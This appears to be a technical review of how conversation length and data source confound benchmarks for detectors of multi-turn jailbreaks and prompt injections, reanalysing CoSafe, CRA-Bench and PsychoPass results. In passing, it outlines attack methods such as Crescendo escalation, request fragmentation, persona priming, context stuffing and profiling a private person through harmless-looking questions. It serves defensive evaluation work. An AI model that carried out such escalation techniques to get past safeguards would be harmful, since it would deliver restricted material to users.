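# Length Confounds and Matched-Generator Controls in Benchmarks for Detecting Conversational Attacks

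## How detectors of conversational attacks are tested and how length can give the answer away

A conversational attack is an attempt to misuse a language model or deceive a person through dialogue. The term covers jailbreaks (conversations that get a model to produce material its developers trained it to refuse), prompt injections (instructions planted in a web page, an email or a tool's output, which the model then follows) and manipulative or fraudulent exchanges. Developers test detectors of these attacks on conversations that contain an attack (positives) and harmless ones (negatives).

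The attacks and the harmless chats in a benchmark usually come from different sources, so they can differ in length. If the attacks mostly run to eight exchanges and the harmless chats to two, a program can separate them fairly well just by counting exchanges. Most work on this problem is in preprints from 2026, many of them by small teams and not yet replicated.

### What a detector takes in and returns

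Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) define the task formally in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*. A conversation is a sequence of messages, each tagged as the user's or the assistant's. The whole conversation is labeled 1 if it is a jailbreak and 0 if it is safe. The detector takes in the sequence and returns an estimate of the probability that the label is 1. Whoever runs the detector picks a threshold, and the detector flags every conversation that scores at or above it. Length is usually measured in turns, where a turn is one user message and the reply to it. Hu and colleagues count each message as a turn, so eight of their turns are four in the usual sense.

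Older filters check one message or one exchange at a time, and attackers found a way around them. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) introduced Crescendo, an attack that opens with a harmless general question and then builds on the model's replies, asking for a little more each time, until the model produces something it would have refused if asked outright. The paper also presents software that automates the attack. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) describes how every exchange can pass such a filter while the conversation as a whole breaks the rules.

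For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues hired experienced red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) to work through HarmBench, a standard list of harmful requests. The red-teamers succeeded on more than 70% of the requests against defences with reported single-digit failure rates under automated single-message attacks. Of the successful attempts, 91.62% took more than one turn.

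A detector for whole conversations must combine many messages into one score. *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (2026) compares two methods on 2,400 conversations. The first joins all the turns into one text and scores it once, while the second scores each turn separately and flags the conversation if any turn looks malicious. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) uses a compromise. It slides a window of a few user messages along the dialogue and takes the highest window score as the score for the conversation.

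Conversation length can affect a detector's output whether it scores the joined text or each turn separately. The detector in the *Bootstrap Aggregation* study accepts at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) when it scores a joined text, so part of a long conversation never reaches it. Turn-by-turn scoring gives longer conversations more chances to be wrongly flagged. Suppose a filter with no length feature wrongly flags 5% of harmless turns, each independently of the rest. It will then flag at least one turn in about 10% of harmless two-turn dialogues (1 − 0.95²) and about 34% of harmless eight-turn ones (1 − 0.95⁸).

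### Where the attacks and the harmless dialogues come from

Benchmarks collect attacks in a few ways, and each affects conversation length differently. Li and colleagues gave every red-teamer up to 30 minutes per attempt, with no limit on turns, and published only the successful attempts. Their dataset, Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ), has 2,912 user messages in 537 conversations, an average of a little over five per conversation. They removed the models' replies before release, so measuring length by the amount of text in the dataset counts only the user messages.

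Most other attacks come from programs. One language model writes the user's messages, another serves as the target, and a third judges whether the attack has succeeded. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *MT-JailBench* that these programs differ in how many turns they allow, how they retry and when they stop. These settings fix much of a conversation's length in advance. In *PsychoPass*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) limited Crescendo to eight turns and set it to stop on success, and their successful attacks averaged 3.3 turns. Sheta and colleagues allowed ten turns, and their 149 confirmed successes averaged 3.13 user messages.

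Attacks can also be assembled from parts, without using a target model. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) describes a test set built by extracting 5,529 injection sentences from single-message attack prompts and combining them into conversations using a few fixed recipes. The recipe determines how many turns each conversation has.

Harmless dialogues come mainly from chat logs, and most logged chats are short. *WildChat* (2024) reports that the first release of its public collection of real ChatGPT conversations averaged 2.52 turns, and that only about 41% of the conversations had more than one. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 1.61 turns for a much larger version of WildChat and 2.02 for LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of logs from a site where visitors try out different models. It gives 3.51 for ShareGPT, which consists of conversations that users chose to share, and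 4.62 for its own collection of shared conversations. The median is one turn for WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and two for the ShareChat collection. People presumably share the chats they think are worth sharing, so the average length of real chats depends considerably on how they were collected.

Alternatively, a language model can write the harmless dialogues, in which case their length depends on the prompt. Sheta and colleagues had initially used 183 such dialogues on topics such as cooking and travel, most only two turns long. The prompt can also specify a length. In *SafeDream* (2026), GPT-4o wrote a harmless dialogue on the topic of each attack "with a similar number of turns".

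A limit in a configuration file or a red-teamer's half-hour session determines the length of an attack, while a logged chat ends when the user has an answer or gets bored, so their lengths need not match. Large benchmarks mix many such sources. Hu and colleagues built one with 14,038 conversations. One family of attacks in it has 5 to 7 messages per conversation and another has 19 to 31. One set of harmless dialogues has 4 to 6 messages, while another has up to 86. They added 278 long harmless dialogues to control for length bias. It is hard to tell whether 278 is enough, because the ranges don't show how conversation lengths are distributed within them.

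### What the scores measure

Reports on detectors often give two numbers for a given threshold, the share of attacks the detector flags and the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless conversations it flags. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also raises the false-positive rate. At a threshold of 0.5, Hu and colleagues' detector flagged 92.1% of the jailbreaks in their benchmark and 2.8% of the safe dialogues.

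The other number, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does away with the threshold. Draw one attack and one harmless dialogue at random and compare their scores:

AUROC = P(attack scores higher) + ½ × P(tie)

A detector that guesses at random scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect one scores 1.0. The ratio of attacks to harmless dialogues in the test set does not change the expected score. This is useful because real traffic contains a far smaller proportion of attacks than benchmarks do.

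Now take 100 attacks, of which 20 have two turns and 80 have eight, and 100 harmless dialogues, of which 80 have two turns and 20 have eight. Let the "detector" be the turn count and nothing else. A random pair can come out in four ways:

| Attack | Harmless dialogue | Share of pairs | Added to AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 turns | 2 turns | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 8 turns | 8 turns | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 0.08 (tie) |
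| 2 turns | 2 turns | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 0.08 (tie) |
| 2 turns | 8 turns | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0 |

The attack is longer in 64% of pairs and the same length in 32%. Ties count as half, so a detector that uses only length has an AUROC of 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, which would be a respectable result for many published detectors.

A classifier whose only input is length is called a length-only baseline. Anyone can match its score on a test set without reading the conversations. A score far below 0.5 is as bad a sign as one far above it. If attacks tend to be shorter, turn count might score 0.20, and flipping the sign turns that into 0.80. The most extreme case so far is the dialogue dataset CoSafe. Mishra and colleagues found that every positive in it has three user turns and every negative has one, so the baseline scores a perfect 1.0.

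The example also shows why subtracting the baseline from a detector's score does not correct for length. Suppose a detector ranks conversations by length first and uses their content only to break ties, and that among conversations of equal length it ranks the attack higher 70% of the time. Its AUROC on the whole set is 0.64 + 0.32 × 0.70, or about 0.86, which is 0.06 above the baseline. The 0.86 overstates how well the detector uses content, and the 0.06 understates it. The informative figure is the 0.70, which only a comparison at equal length can provide.

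A threshold that flags every eight-turn conversation catches 80 of the 100 attacks at a false-positive rate of 20%, and the only stricter threshold flags nothing. A service with 10,000 harmless conversations a day and the same mix of lengths would raise 2,000 false alarms. If its users preferred longer chats and half of their harmless conversations ran to eight turns, it would raise 5,000, with no change in the detector or the attacks.

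The problem is older than chatbots. In the late 2010s, researchers found that classifiers trained to judge whether a second sentence follows from a first could often get the answer from the second sentence alone. The people who wrote the examples tended to use certain words, such as "not" and "nobody" when asked for a contradiction, and the classifiers had learned these patterns.

### Length and authorship are separate leaks

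There is an obvious objection to all this. If attacks in the wild really do take longer than ordinary chats, then length is evidence, and a detector is right to use it. The figures above lend this some support. A rule that flags anything longer than one turn would catch nearly 92% of Li and colleagues' successful HarmBench attacks and about 41% of the first WildChat release, which works out at an AUROC of roughly 0.75. (It would also be useless in practice, since it flags two in five ordinary conversations.)

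A length confound is a difference in length between positives and negatives that predicts the label and results from how someone made the data. A natural tendency for attacks to be longer is not a confound in this sense. Ozmen and Majumdar's eight-turn ceiling comes from their software, and a real attacker has no reason to keep to it, so a detector that learns the ceiling gains nothing it can use elsewhere. Separating the artificial part of a length difference from the natural part is difficult in any given dataset, which is a good reason to test at equal length even if one considers length fair evidence.

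A source confound resembles a length confound, but the label is predicted by traces of where the conversations came from. It arises when positives and negatives come from different corpora, writers or models. The test set in *Peak + Accumulation*, for example, combines attacks assembled from one corpus with 10,000 logs from WildChat. Pairing MHJ with logs such as WildChat's also creates a source confound. MHJ's red-teamers were all native English speakers from the United States or Canada, whereas WildChat spans 76 languages by Yan and colleagues' count. A classifier could identify some of the negatives in that set just by detecting which conversations are not in English.

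The two confounds often occur together, because a change of source tends to change the length, but either can occur alone. Ozmen and Majumdar compared successful attacks with failed ones, all written by the same program, and length still distinguished the two groups. Sheta and colleagues drew 2,000 WildChat conversations with turn counts matched to those of MHJ, but the MHJ conversations still came from red-teamers and the WildChat ones from ordinary users.

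Length matching means choosing, cutting or generating conversations so that both classes have the same distribution of lengths, which is meant to bring the length-only baseline down to 0.5. A matched-generator negative is a harmless conversation made by the same model and procedure as the attacks, with only the harmful aim removed. It is meant to remove differences of style, vocabulary and format, so that the aim is the main thing left to detect. *SafeDream* applies this control only partly, because GPT-4o wrote its harmless dialogues to fit each attack's topic but a different system generated the attacks. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) uses closer matches, with negatives that keep the same point in an AI agent's task and the same tool output and lack only the injected text. Using the same generator does not guarantee the same length, because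 a model with no harmful goal to work towards may finish sooner. Matching the number of turns does not guarantee it either, because one eight-turn dialogue can have several times as many tokens as another.

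## CoSafe and CRA-Bench, where unequal turn counts were replaced by equal ones

CoSafe was originally built to test language models, not detectors. Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *CoSafe*, tested whether a model that refuses a harmful question would answer it when the user had named the sensitive part earlier and the question only referred back to it. They took 1,400 harmful prompts from an existing collection, BeaverTails, and had GPT-4 write a conversation that might have led up to each one. For example, a question about how to fry a computer's processor becomes a chat about what processors do and what overheating does to them, ending with a question about how to cause "such damage". They told GPT-4 to write two earlier exchanges and one final question, so every dialogue has three user messages.

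A later public dataset, which Mishra and colleagues used, builds on CoSafe and adds negatives. Its 1,800 conversations consist of 750 gradual escalations as positives and 1,050 other conversations as negatives. Every positive has three user turns and every negative has one, which produced the perfect turn-count baseline mentioned earlier. In many of the negatives the user makes a harmful request outright, so a detector that does well on this dataset has mostly learned to tell gradual attacks from single-message ones.

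### Why almost every detector looked perfect

Mishra and colleagues' simplest detector is a weighted sum of three signals, which they compute after every turn:

score = 0.35 × drift + 0.45 × entities + 0.20 × refusal trend

Drift measures how far the conversation has moved from its opening. A small embedding model turns the opening and the current state of the conversation into vectors, and drift is one minus their cosine similarity, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The entity signal rises as the model's replies disclose more about people, places and organisations, with sensitive details weighted more heavily. The refusal trend rises as refusals and hedges, identified by a keyword list, become rarer. The conversation's score is the highest score at any turn.

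On CoSafe this sum reached an AUROC of 0.9999, and drift alone reached 1.0000. A conversation with one turn cannot drift. Drift averaged 0.000 in the negatives, none of which scored above 0.018, and 0.152 in the positives. The formula does not include turn count, but drift is a proxy feature, one that varies with length without measuring it directly. On this dataset it gives the same result as counting turns. When Mishra and colleagues removed drift from the sum, the AUROC fell to 0.79.

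GPT-4o-mini, which judged the full transcripts, had the worst result. It scored 0.659, and at a threshold that caught 90% of the positives, it flagged 91% of the negatives. It was probably right about many of those negatives, since a harmful request is harmful whether or not earlier turns build up to it, so reading the conversation put it at a disadvantage on this dataset.

With the threshold that worked on CoSafe (0.018), the weighted sum flagged all 120 harmless multi-turn chats in a sample from ShareGPT.

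Mishra and colleagues report all of this themselves and use CoSafe only as a diagnostic. They also tried to compare positives and negatives of the same length, but could not because no length has both. They then searched 200,000 real English conversations from WildChat and found 59 that escalated according to its moderation labels. Turn count alone scored 0.68 at separating these from 59 harmless ones. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that attacks and ordinary chats naturally differ somewhat in length, though much less than they do in CoSafe.

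### The same attacks against three-turn chats

They then kept the 750 CoSafe attacks and replaced the negatives with 132 ShareGPT conversations that had exactly three user turns and no unsafe keywords, so turn count now scores 0.5.

The weighted sum's AUROC fell from 0.9999 to 0.083, which is strong separation in the wrong direction. Given a random attack and a random harmless chat, it scored the harmless chat higher about 92% of the time.

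Mishra and colleagues attribute the inverted ranking to drift, which responds to any change of topic, because ordinary users change topic a lot. But when they later compared the same 750 attacks with 222 three-turn ShareGPT chats, drift alone scored 0.616 while the weighted sum scored 0.063. If drift were inverting the ranking, it should score far below 0.5 on its own. The entity signal is a more likely cause. It carries the largest weight, it rises with the names and places in the model's replies, and Mishra and colleagues remark elsewhere that long ShareGPT conversations saturate it. If so, the two classes still had unequal amounts of text despite their equal turn counts, and length still affected the scores through the entity count. They report no text lengths for the two classes, so this remains a guess.

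They also tested CRA-Net, a small neural network that learns how to combine the signals. (CRA stands for conversational risk accumulation, their name for harm that builds up over a conversation.) It reached an AUROC of 0.9917 on the matched set, with a false-positive rate of 0.4545 at 90% detection. Those two numbers cannot both come from sliding one threshold along one set of scores. A false-positive rate of 0.4545 means that 60 of the 132 chats scored above the threshold. At 90% detection, a tenth of the attacks scored below it. Each of those chats outranks each of those attacks, so the share of pairs in the wrong order is at least

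0.4545 × 0.10 ≈ 0.045

and the AUROC can be at most about 0.955. Allowing for ties at the threshold raises the ceiling to about 0.977 and no further. The reported AUROC leaves room for less than 1% of pairs in the wrong order.

The paper's general rule is to set the threshold on validation data from its own benchmark, CRA-Bench, at the point where the detector catches 90% of the attacks there. It doesn't specify which data were used for the matched CoSafe set. Unless one of the figures is wrong, the threshold came from some other dataset, and the "90%" describes that one. With an AUROC of 0.9917 and 45% of the benign chats above the threshold, at most 1.8% of the attacks in the matched set can lie below it (0.0083 / 0.4545), so the detector caught at least 98% of them. A threshold that caught 90% of these attacks would have flagged at most about 8% of the benign chats. On this reading, CRA-Net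 ranked the conversations well, but its threshold did not transfer to the matched set.

A detector may have been able to rank these conversations well without recognising an attack. GPT-4 wrote both sides of the exchanges leading up to each CoSafe question, under instructions to keep the conversation coherent and make the assistant's replies as detailed as possible, whereas the ShareGPT chats come from real users. Matching the turn counts removed the turn-count confound but introduced a source confound.

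### Training a detector to ignore length

Changing the test set is one response to a length confound. Mishra and colleagues also tried to change what the detector learns.

CRA-Net has about 52,000 parameters. It takes eight numbers for each turn and updates a running summary of the conversation, which it uses to estimate the probability of an attack. Three of the eight are the signals described above. Two more measure length directly: the position of the turn in the conversation and the number of tokens in the model's reply. The rest are a count of newly mentioned entities, a refusal probability and the score from an existing single-turn filter. A network like this, trained on CoSafe, could reach perfect accuracy using only the turn's position, so training would do little to make it use the other inputs.

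Mishra and colleagues' first remedy is length-balanced minibatches. Each small batch of training examples contains positives and negatives with the same distribution of lengths, so length does not predict the label within the batch. The method needs both classes at each length. CoSafe, the dataset they cite as the reason for balancing, has no length with both, so it cannot be used to build balanced batches.

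The second remedy is a gradient-reversal head. They attach a small extra predictor (the head) to the network and train it to recover the turn number from the network's running summary. Ordinary training would adjust the network to help the head. Here the adjustment has its sign flipped before it reaches the network's weights *w*:

w ← w − η (∇L_label − λ ∇L_turns)

L_label is the error in detecting attacks, L_turns is the head's error in recovering the turn number, η is the step size, and λ is the strength of the penalty (0.05 by default). The network therefore gets better at detecting attacks and reveals less about how many turns have passed, while the head keeps getting better at recovering the turn number. The penalty covers only the turn number, so the network can still use the length of the replies, which is one of its inputs.

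With the head switched off (λ = 0), CRA-Net's false-positive rate on the matched CoSafe set was 1.0, against 0.4545 with it on. Without the head, the model gave nearly every conversation, harmless or not, a score close to 1. A plausible explanation is that it had learned from CoSafe that three turns mean an attack, but Mishra and colleagues don't say what they trained it on for this comparison.

Yet the AUROC without the head was 1.0000, slightly higher than with it. The ranking was already perfect, so some threshold would have separated the two classes without error. The head therefore helped on this set by moving scores relative to a threshold chosen elsewhere, not by improving the ranking.

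On CoSafe, CRA-Net scored 1.0000 both with and without the head. When length predicts the label in every training example, a network that discarded all information about length would also lose all information about the label.

### Eight turns in every session

The more thorough fix was to write a new benchmark. Mishra and colleagues first described CRA-Bench in an April 2026 preprint as a specification, with simulated results to illustrate it. The later version contains actual conversations, which they call sessions. CRA-Bench v0.1 has 1,200 of them, each with eight user turns. Half are attacks and half are benign twins on the same topics, split evenly across three families of attack:

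- In fragmentation, the user breaks a forbidden request into pieces that each look innocent and asks for them one at a time.
- In behavioural conditioning, the user keeps reframing a request and pressing a little further until the model stops refusing.
- In aggregation leakage, the user collects harmless-looking facts about a person until together they expose that person.

Turn count has an AUROC of 0.5 on this set by construction. The same program generates both classes, which should also control for the source confound. Hu and colleagues take a related approach in their benchmark, adding synthetic harmless dialogues that change topic and grow more complex, as attacks do.

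Mishra and colleagues used 60% of the sessions for training, 20% for validation, where they chose the thresholds, and the remaining 240 sessions for testing. The weighted sum, which had performed very well on CoSafe, scored 0.598 on the test set, and at its threshold it flagged two thirds of the benign twins. Drift alone scored 0.553. CRA-Net scored 0.993 and flagged one of the 120 benign twins.

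The overall result looks like what a controlled benchmark should show, although the details are less reassuring. Once turn counts are equal, the proxy feature's performance collapses, while a detector that uses more of the conversation still works.

### Template wording

A program generates CRA-Bench by filling in templates. Version 0.1 uses 75 fixed strings with slots for names and topics, and although the same program writes both classes, attacks and benign twins mostly draw on separate strings. The most frequent user message in v0.1 occurs 200 times. Each family has 200 attacks and 200 twins, so that message may well appear in every attack or every twin in one family, in which case it would be enough to identify the label of all 200 sessions.

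CRA-Net takes eight numbers per turn as input, not the words themselves, but it can still learn templates because a fixed sentence produces nearly the same numbers each time. Mishra and colleagues split the data by session, so the same templates appear in the training and test sets.

They built v0.2 to measure the effect. GPT-4o-mini wrote eight paraphrases of each template, bringing the total to 675 strings, and the generator drew from this larger pool with everything else unchanged. The number of distinct user messages rose from 1,197 to 3,359, and the most frequent one occurs 36 times. They then trained and tested every detector again. The table gives AUROC on both versions and on each family in v0.2.

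| Detector | v0.1 | v0.2 | Fragmentation (v0.2) | Conditioning (v0.2) | Aggregation (v0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.598 | 0.569 | 0.971 | 0.981 | 0.336 |
| CRA-Net, with turn-count head | 0.993 | 0.829 | 0.417 | 0.895 | 0.867 |
| CRA-Net, without it | 0.881 | 0.931 | 0.833 | 1.000 | 0.991 |
| CRA-Net DA | 0.919 | 0.919 | 0.735 | 0.996 | 0.979 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

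CRA-Net's score fell by 0.16, and on fragmentation it did worse than chance. Mishra and colleagues conclude that about 0.16 of the original score came from memorised templates. The amount could be larger, because memorising is harder in v0.2 but still possible, as the training and test sessions share one pool of strings. A stricter version would reserve some paraphrases for the test set.

Every session in CRA-Bench has eight turns, so the turn-count head has no length confound to remove. Yet in the two middle rows, it appears to raise the score by 0.11 on v0.1 and lower it by 0.10 on v0.2. On a later version with five attack families, the network without the head did as well or better on four of the five. These differences look more like variation between training runs than an effect of controlling for length. The published confidence intervals wouldn't capture that variation, because they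 come from resampling the test sessions and not from training the network several times.

CRA-Net DA (for "domain-adversarial") adds a second gradient-reversal head, which penalises the network for encoding the attack family. Mishra and colleagues recommend it because its AUROC is 0.919 on both versions, which they take as evidence that paraphrasing does not affect it. But the match looks like a coincidence, because its score on fragmentation rose from 0.534 on v0.1, close to chance, to 0.735 on v0.2, while its scores on the other two families fell slightly.

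### Twins about famous people

On v0.1, the weighted sum scored 0.985 on fragmentation and 1.000 on conditioning, but only 0.159 on aggregation leakage. The benign twins in that last family ask about historical figures such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing, while the attacks ask about invented people. The name-recognition software finds more names in the sessions about famous people. According to Mishra and colleagues, the entity signal therefore ranks the harmless sessions above the attacks.

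Their ablations (runs with one signal removed) suggest that drift caused the low score instead. Removing the entity signal lowered the AUROC on aggregation from 0.159 to 0.000, while removing drift raised it to 0.678. Drift alone scored 0.000, so every benign twin in the test set drifted further from its opening than every attack did. Perhaps questions about a famous life cover more ground than questions about one invented person's details. The choice of whom the benign sessions would be about made the twins differ from the attacks in more than harm.

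CRA-Net can learn to use a signal whose direction is reversed, and it scored 1.000 on aggregation in v0.1. It may have learned to detect someone assembling a profile of a private person, but it may equally have learned that the sessions that stay on topic in this family are the attacks, which would be useless in deployment. Results on the test set can't show which it learned. Paraphrasing doesn't help, because v0.2 keeps the same people.

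### Attack families left out of training

A better test is to train the detector on some families and score it on another. If CRA-Net had learned to recognize risk building up over a conversation, it should do reasonably well on a family it has never seen. Mishra and colleagues ran this test on both versions. They then added two more families, bringing the benchmark to 2,000 sessions, and ran the test again. In persona priming, the user coaxes the model into playing an unrestricted character and makes the harmful request within the role-play, while the twin contains only creative requests. In context stuffing, the user buries the harmful request among long harmless questions, and the twin contains only the harmless questions.

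| Family left out | v0.1, trained on two families | v0.2, trained on two families | v0.2, trained on four families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragmentation | 0.447 | 0.161 | 0.339 |
| Conditioning | 1.000 | 0.914 | 1.000 |
| Aggregation | 0.000 | 0.076 | 0.418 |
| Persona priming | – | – | 0.745 |
| Context stuffing | – | – | 0.636 |

Only conditioning carries over reliably, probably because the refusals tail off in much the same way across templates. The 0.000 for aggregation fits the drift explanation. Attacks in the other two families drift more than their twins, so a network trained on those families learns to treat drift as a sign of an attack, which ranks the aggregation conversations in exactly the wrong order.

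More training families seem to help. Mishra and colleagues report that the average over left-out families rose from 0.384 to 0.628 with four training families instead of two. Part of that gain comes from adding two easier families to the average. On the original three, the average rose to 0.586, which is a real improvement but still not far above guessing. The family-adversarial version, designed for this problem, averaged 0.259 with two training families and 0.647 with four.

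Mishra and colleagues state that their claims cover only the attack families CRA-Net trained on, and that it is not a general detector. They are right, and this limit makes the 0.993 much less impressive. CRA-Net still relied on features specific to each family's templates, even with equal turn counts and matched topics.

### General-purpose judges

GPT-4o-mini got every ranking right on both versions. Two openly available safety classifiers did nearly as well on the five-family set. The one-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 scored 0.996, and Qwen3Guard, which is smaller, scored 0.992. None of the three models was trained on CRA-Bench, so none could have memorised its templates.

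This could count in the benchmark's favour, since it shows that the text contains enough information to tell the classes apart. It also means that anything that reads the whole conversation can easily spot the attacks. A benchmark on which a small off-the-shelf classifier scores above 0.99 is of little use for comparing good detectors.

It also raises doubt about whether these are the attacks Mishra and colleagues had in mind, in which no single turn looks harmful. An ordinary safety filter, run on each turn separately, should find nothing in such attacks. Their turn-by-turn baseline uses drift instead of a safety filter, so it doesn't test this. If some of the attacks contain one plainly harmful message, a judge could score well by finding it and ignoring the other seven turns.

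They argue that judges are too slow and costly for live monitoring, and that CRA-Net takes a fraction of a millisecond. That figure excludes computing its signals, which took 73 milliseconds per turn on their hardware for an eight-turn session. Llama Guard 3 took 84 milliseconds to process a full eight-turn transcript.

### Attacks from outside the benchmark

In the last test, Mishra and colleagues apply detectors trained on CRA-Bench v0.2 to the 750 CoSafe attacks and the 222 three-turn ShareGPT chats mentioned earlier. They call this set Human-CRA-Transfer and describe the attacks as human-written. They report scores of 0.919 for CRA-Net and 0.929 for CRA-Net DA, and present these results as closing the gap between synthetic and real attacks.

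GPT-4 wrote most of the CoSafe dialogues, so the label "human-written" is mostly wrong. People wrote or collected the original one-line prompts, but GPT-4 turned them into dialogues, and Yu and colleagues intervened by hand only where GPT-4 refused the content. They also checked 50 of the dialogues and found 3 in which the final question had changed its meaning or lost some of its force, so a few of the positives may not be proper attacks. The test shows that CRA-Net can rank dialogues from a different generator and with a different number of turns, but it doesn't show whether CRA-Net could handle a human attacker.

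This set also has the source confound, and here we can gauge its size. The weighted sum scored 0.063, so reversing its sign gives 0.937, higher than either version of CRA-Net. The reversed score would be unusable in practice because it rates conversations as more dangerous when they drift less and mention fewer names. But it shows that a crude difference between GPT-4's dialogues and ShareGPT's chats is enough to produce an AUROC above 0.93 without any recognition of harm. CRA-Net never trained on that difference, so its 0.919 may reflect real recognition of harm, but the score alone can't confirm this.

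Among the judges, Qwen3Guard scored 0.997, while Llama Guard 3, almost perfect on CRA-Bench, dropped to 0.695. Mishra and colleagues also report a false-positive rate of 1.0 at 90% detection for Qwen3Guard, which is inconsistent with its 0.997 score in the same way as the CoSafe figures. They say they computed this rate on the transfer set itself, so a threshold from another dataset can't explain the inconsistency, and at least one of the two numbers must be wrong.

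The CRA-Net threshold that was set to catch 90% of the attacks in CRA-Bench caught 20.7% of those in CoSafe, while flagging 1.8% of the ShareGPT chats. Turn count may be part of the reason. CRA-Net was trained only on eight-turn sessions, with errors on later turns counting for more, so its score may not have time to rise in a conversation that ends after three turns. Fixing the number of turns makes the comparison within a benchmark fair, but it also means the detector is trained on only one length.

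Mishra and colleagues instead set the threshold on ordinary chats, choosing one that flags at most 1% of 1,000 ShareGPT conversations. They report that CRA-Net DA then catches every attack in the five-family test set, and they recommend this setting for deployment. The figures behind it are inconsistent, because a stricter threshold cannot catch more attacks. The detector reportedly catches 90% of the attacks and flags all 1,000 chats at a threshold of 0.476, but catches 100% of the attacks and flags none of the chats at 0.492. The 90% may be the target from the validation set rather than a measurement, but then a tenth of the validation attacks scored below 0.476 while no test attack scored below 0.492, which is hard to believe of two random samples from the same generator. Even if both sets of figures are right, all 1,000 chats scored within 0.016 of one another, so a slight shift in how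 people chat could raise the false-positive rate from zero to nearly 100%.

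## PsychoPass, where attacks stop as soon as they succeed

As in CRA-Bench, a single program produced all the conversations in PsychoPass. CRA-Bench gives every session eight turns, but PsychoPass ended each conversation as soon as the attack worked, so the number of turns depended on the outcome.

Ozmen and Majumdar generated 7,525 Crescendo attacks with PyRIT, an open-source tool for automated red-teaming. A small Llama model wrote the attacker's messages. After each reply from the target, a judge model rated from 0 to 1 how fully the reply met the harmful goal. The program stopped and recorded a success the first time a rating passed 0.8. If no rating had passed 0.8 after eight turns, it recorded a failure. When a target refused, the program could delete the exchange and try again with different wording, up to twice per attack. Four models served as targets, and 69.6% of the attacks succeeded.

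The classifiers had to distinguish successful attacks (the positives) from failed ones (the negatives), so there are no benign dialogues. This design removes most of the source confound that affected the CoSafe comparison, because the same model wrote the attacker's side of every conversation, with goals from the same lists. But without benign dialogues, the study can't measure how often the classifiers would flag an ordinary chat.

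### Turn count records the outcome

Every failed attack lasts exactly eight turns, while the successful ones average 3.3. Any conversation shorter than eight turns must be a success. The only ones that turn count can't settle are the eight-turn conversations, which include all the failures and the few successes that came on the last turn. If *s* is the share of successes that came on turn eight, then ranking the conversations from shortest to longest gives

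AUROC = 1 − s/2

because those last-turn successes tie with every failure.

Ozmen and Majumdar trained two simple classifiers, logistic regression and gradient boosting (which adds up many small decision trees). With turn count among the features, the AUROC was 0.991. They don't report a length-only baseline, but turn count alone would also give an AUROC of 0.991 if 1.8% of the successes, or about 95 conversations, happened on turn eight.

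The attacks and negatives chosen for CoSafe happened to differ in length. In PsychoPass, a successful attack both makes a conversation a positive and ends it, so the length difference arises while the attack is running. Using the same generator for both classes or matching their topics can't prevent this.

A live monitor can't use the total number of turns as a signal, because the total is known only when the attack is over. At turn three, an attack about to succeed and one that will fail at turn eight have both lasted three turns.

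Future information can also enter a test less obviously, through the choice of when to make the prediction. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, studied programs that predict whether an AI agent will fail at a task it is still working on. They rebuilt one published predictor, Automata, which makes its prediction after a given fraction of the run. It scored 0.630 at the 25% point, but only 0.566 at a fixed turn that covered about as much of the run. Finding the 25% point requires knowing the run's final length, which scored 0.614 on its own.

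### Path length as a proxy for turn count

Removing turn count from the features made no difference. The AUROC stayed at 0.991 because the other features contained the same information.

Those features describe a conversation as a path. An encoder turns each message into a vector, so a conversation of *N* messages becomes a sequence of points v₁, …, v_N, with two points per turn. Ozmen and Majumdar used two encoders. One is based on which words a message contains, with rarer words weighted more heavily, and the other is a neural embedding model. Path length is the sum of the distances between successive points:

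L = ‖v₂ − v₁‖ + ‖v₃ − v₂‖ + … + ‖v_N − v_{N−1}‖ = (N − 1) × average step

A three-turn conversation has six messages and five steps, and an eight-turn conversation has 16 messages and 15 steps. The longer conversation has the longer path unless its steps are, on average, less than a third as long as the shorter conversation's. Path length is therefore a proxy for conversation length.

To find out which features the classifiers relied on, Ozmen and Majumdar shuffled the values of one feature at a time across conversations and measured how much performance dropped. Turn count mattered most when it was available. Without it, path length mattered most, and shuffling it caused a similar drop under both encoders.

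Deleting path length as well would still have left the number of messages, N, recoverable from other features. These include the straight-line distance between the first and last message, *D*, and a "velocity" defined as *D*/N. Dividing the distance by the velocity gives N. If path length is kept, dividing it by the average step gives N − 1.

This may explain an oddity in the results. After turn count was removed, the leading features were path length, average step and velocity. Ozmen and Majumdar say all three scale with the number of steps. The definition of average step doesn't make it scale this way, since it is already divided by the number of steps. But a classifier could still use it to convert path length back into a count.

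A proxy can also reverse a result. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) tracked the internal states of language models as they worked through problems and measured the directness of each path, meaning the straight-line distance from start to end divided by path length. Models write more on harder problems, and longer paths are less direct because they have more steps, so in the raw data harder problems had less direct paths. Gjølbye and colleagues then fitted directness to the logarithm of the number of tokens and kept only what the fit left unexplained. After this correction, the relationship changed sign for reasoning-trained models, with a median correlation between difficulty and directness of +0.41 in competitive programming, +0.26 in logic puzzles and a negligible +0.05 in mathematics.

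The same correction would work badly on PsychoPass, because the correction needs conversations of varied lengths in both classes and the failed attacks are all the same length. A trend line fitted to all the conversations would absorb much of the difference between success and failure along with the effect of length.

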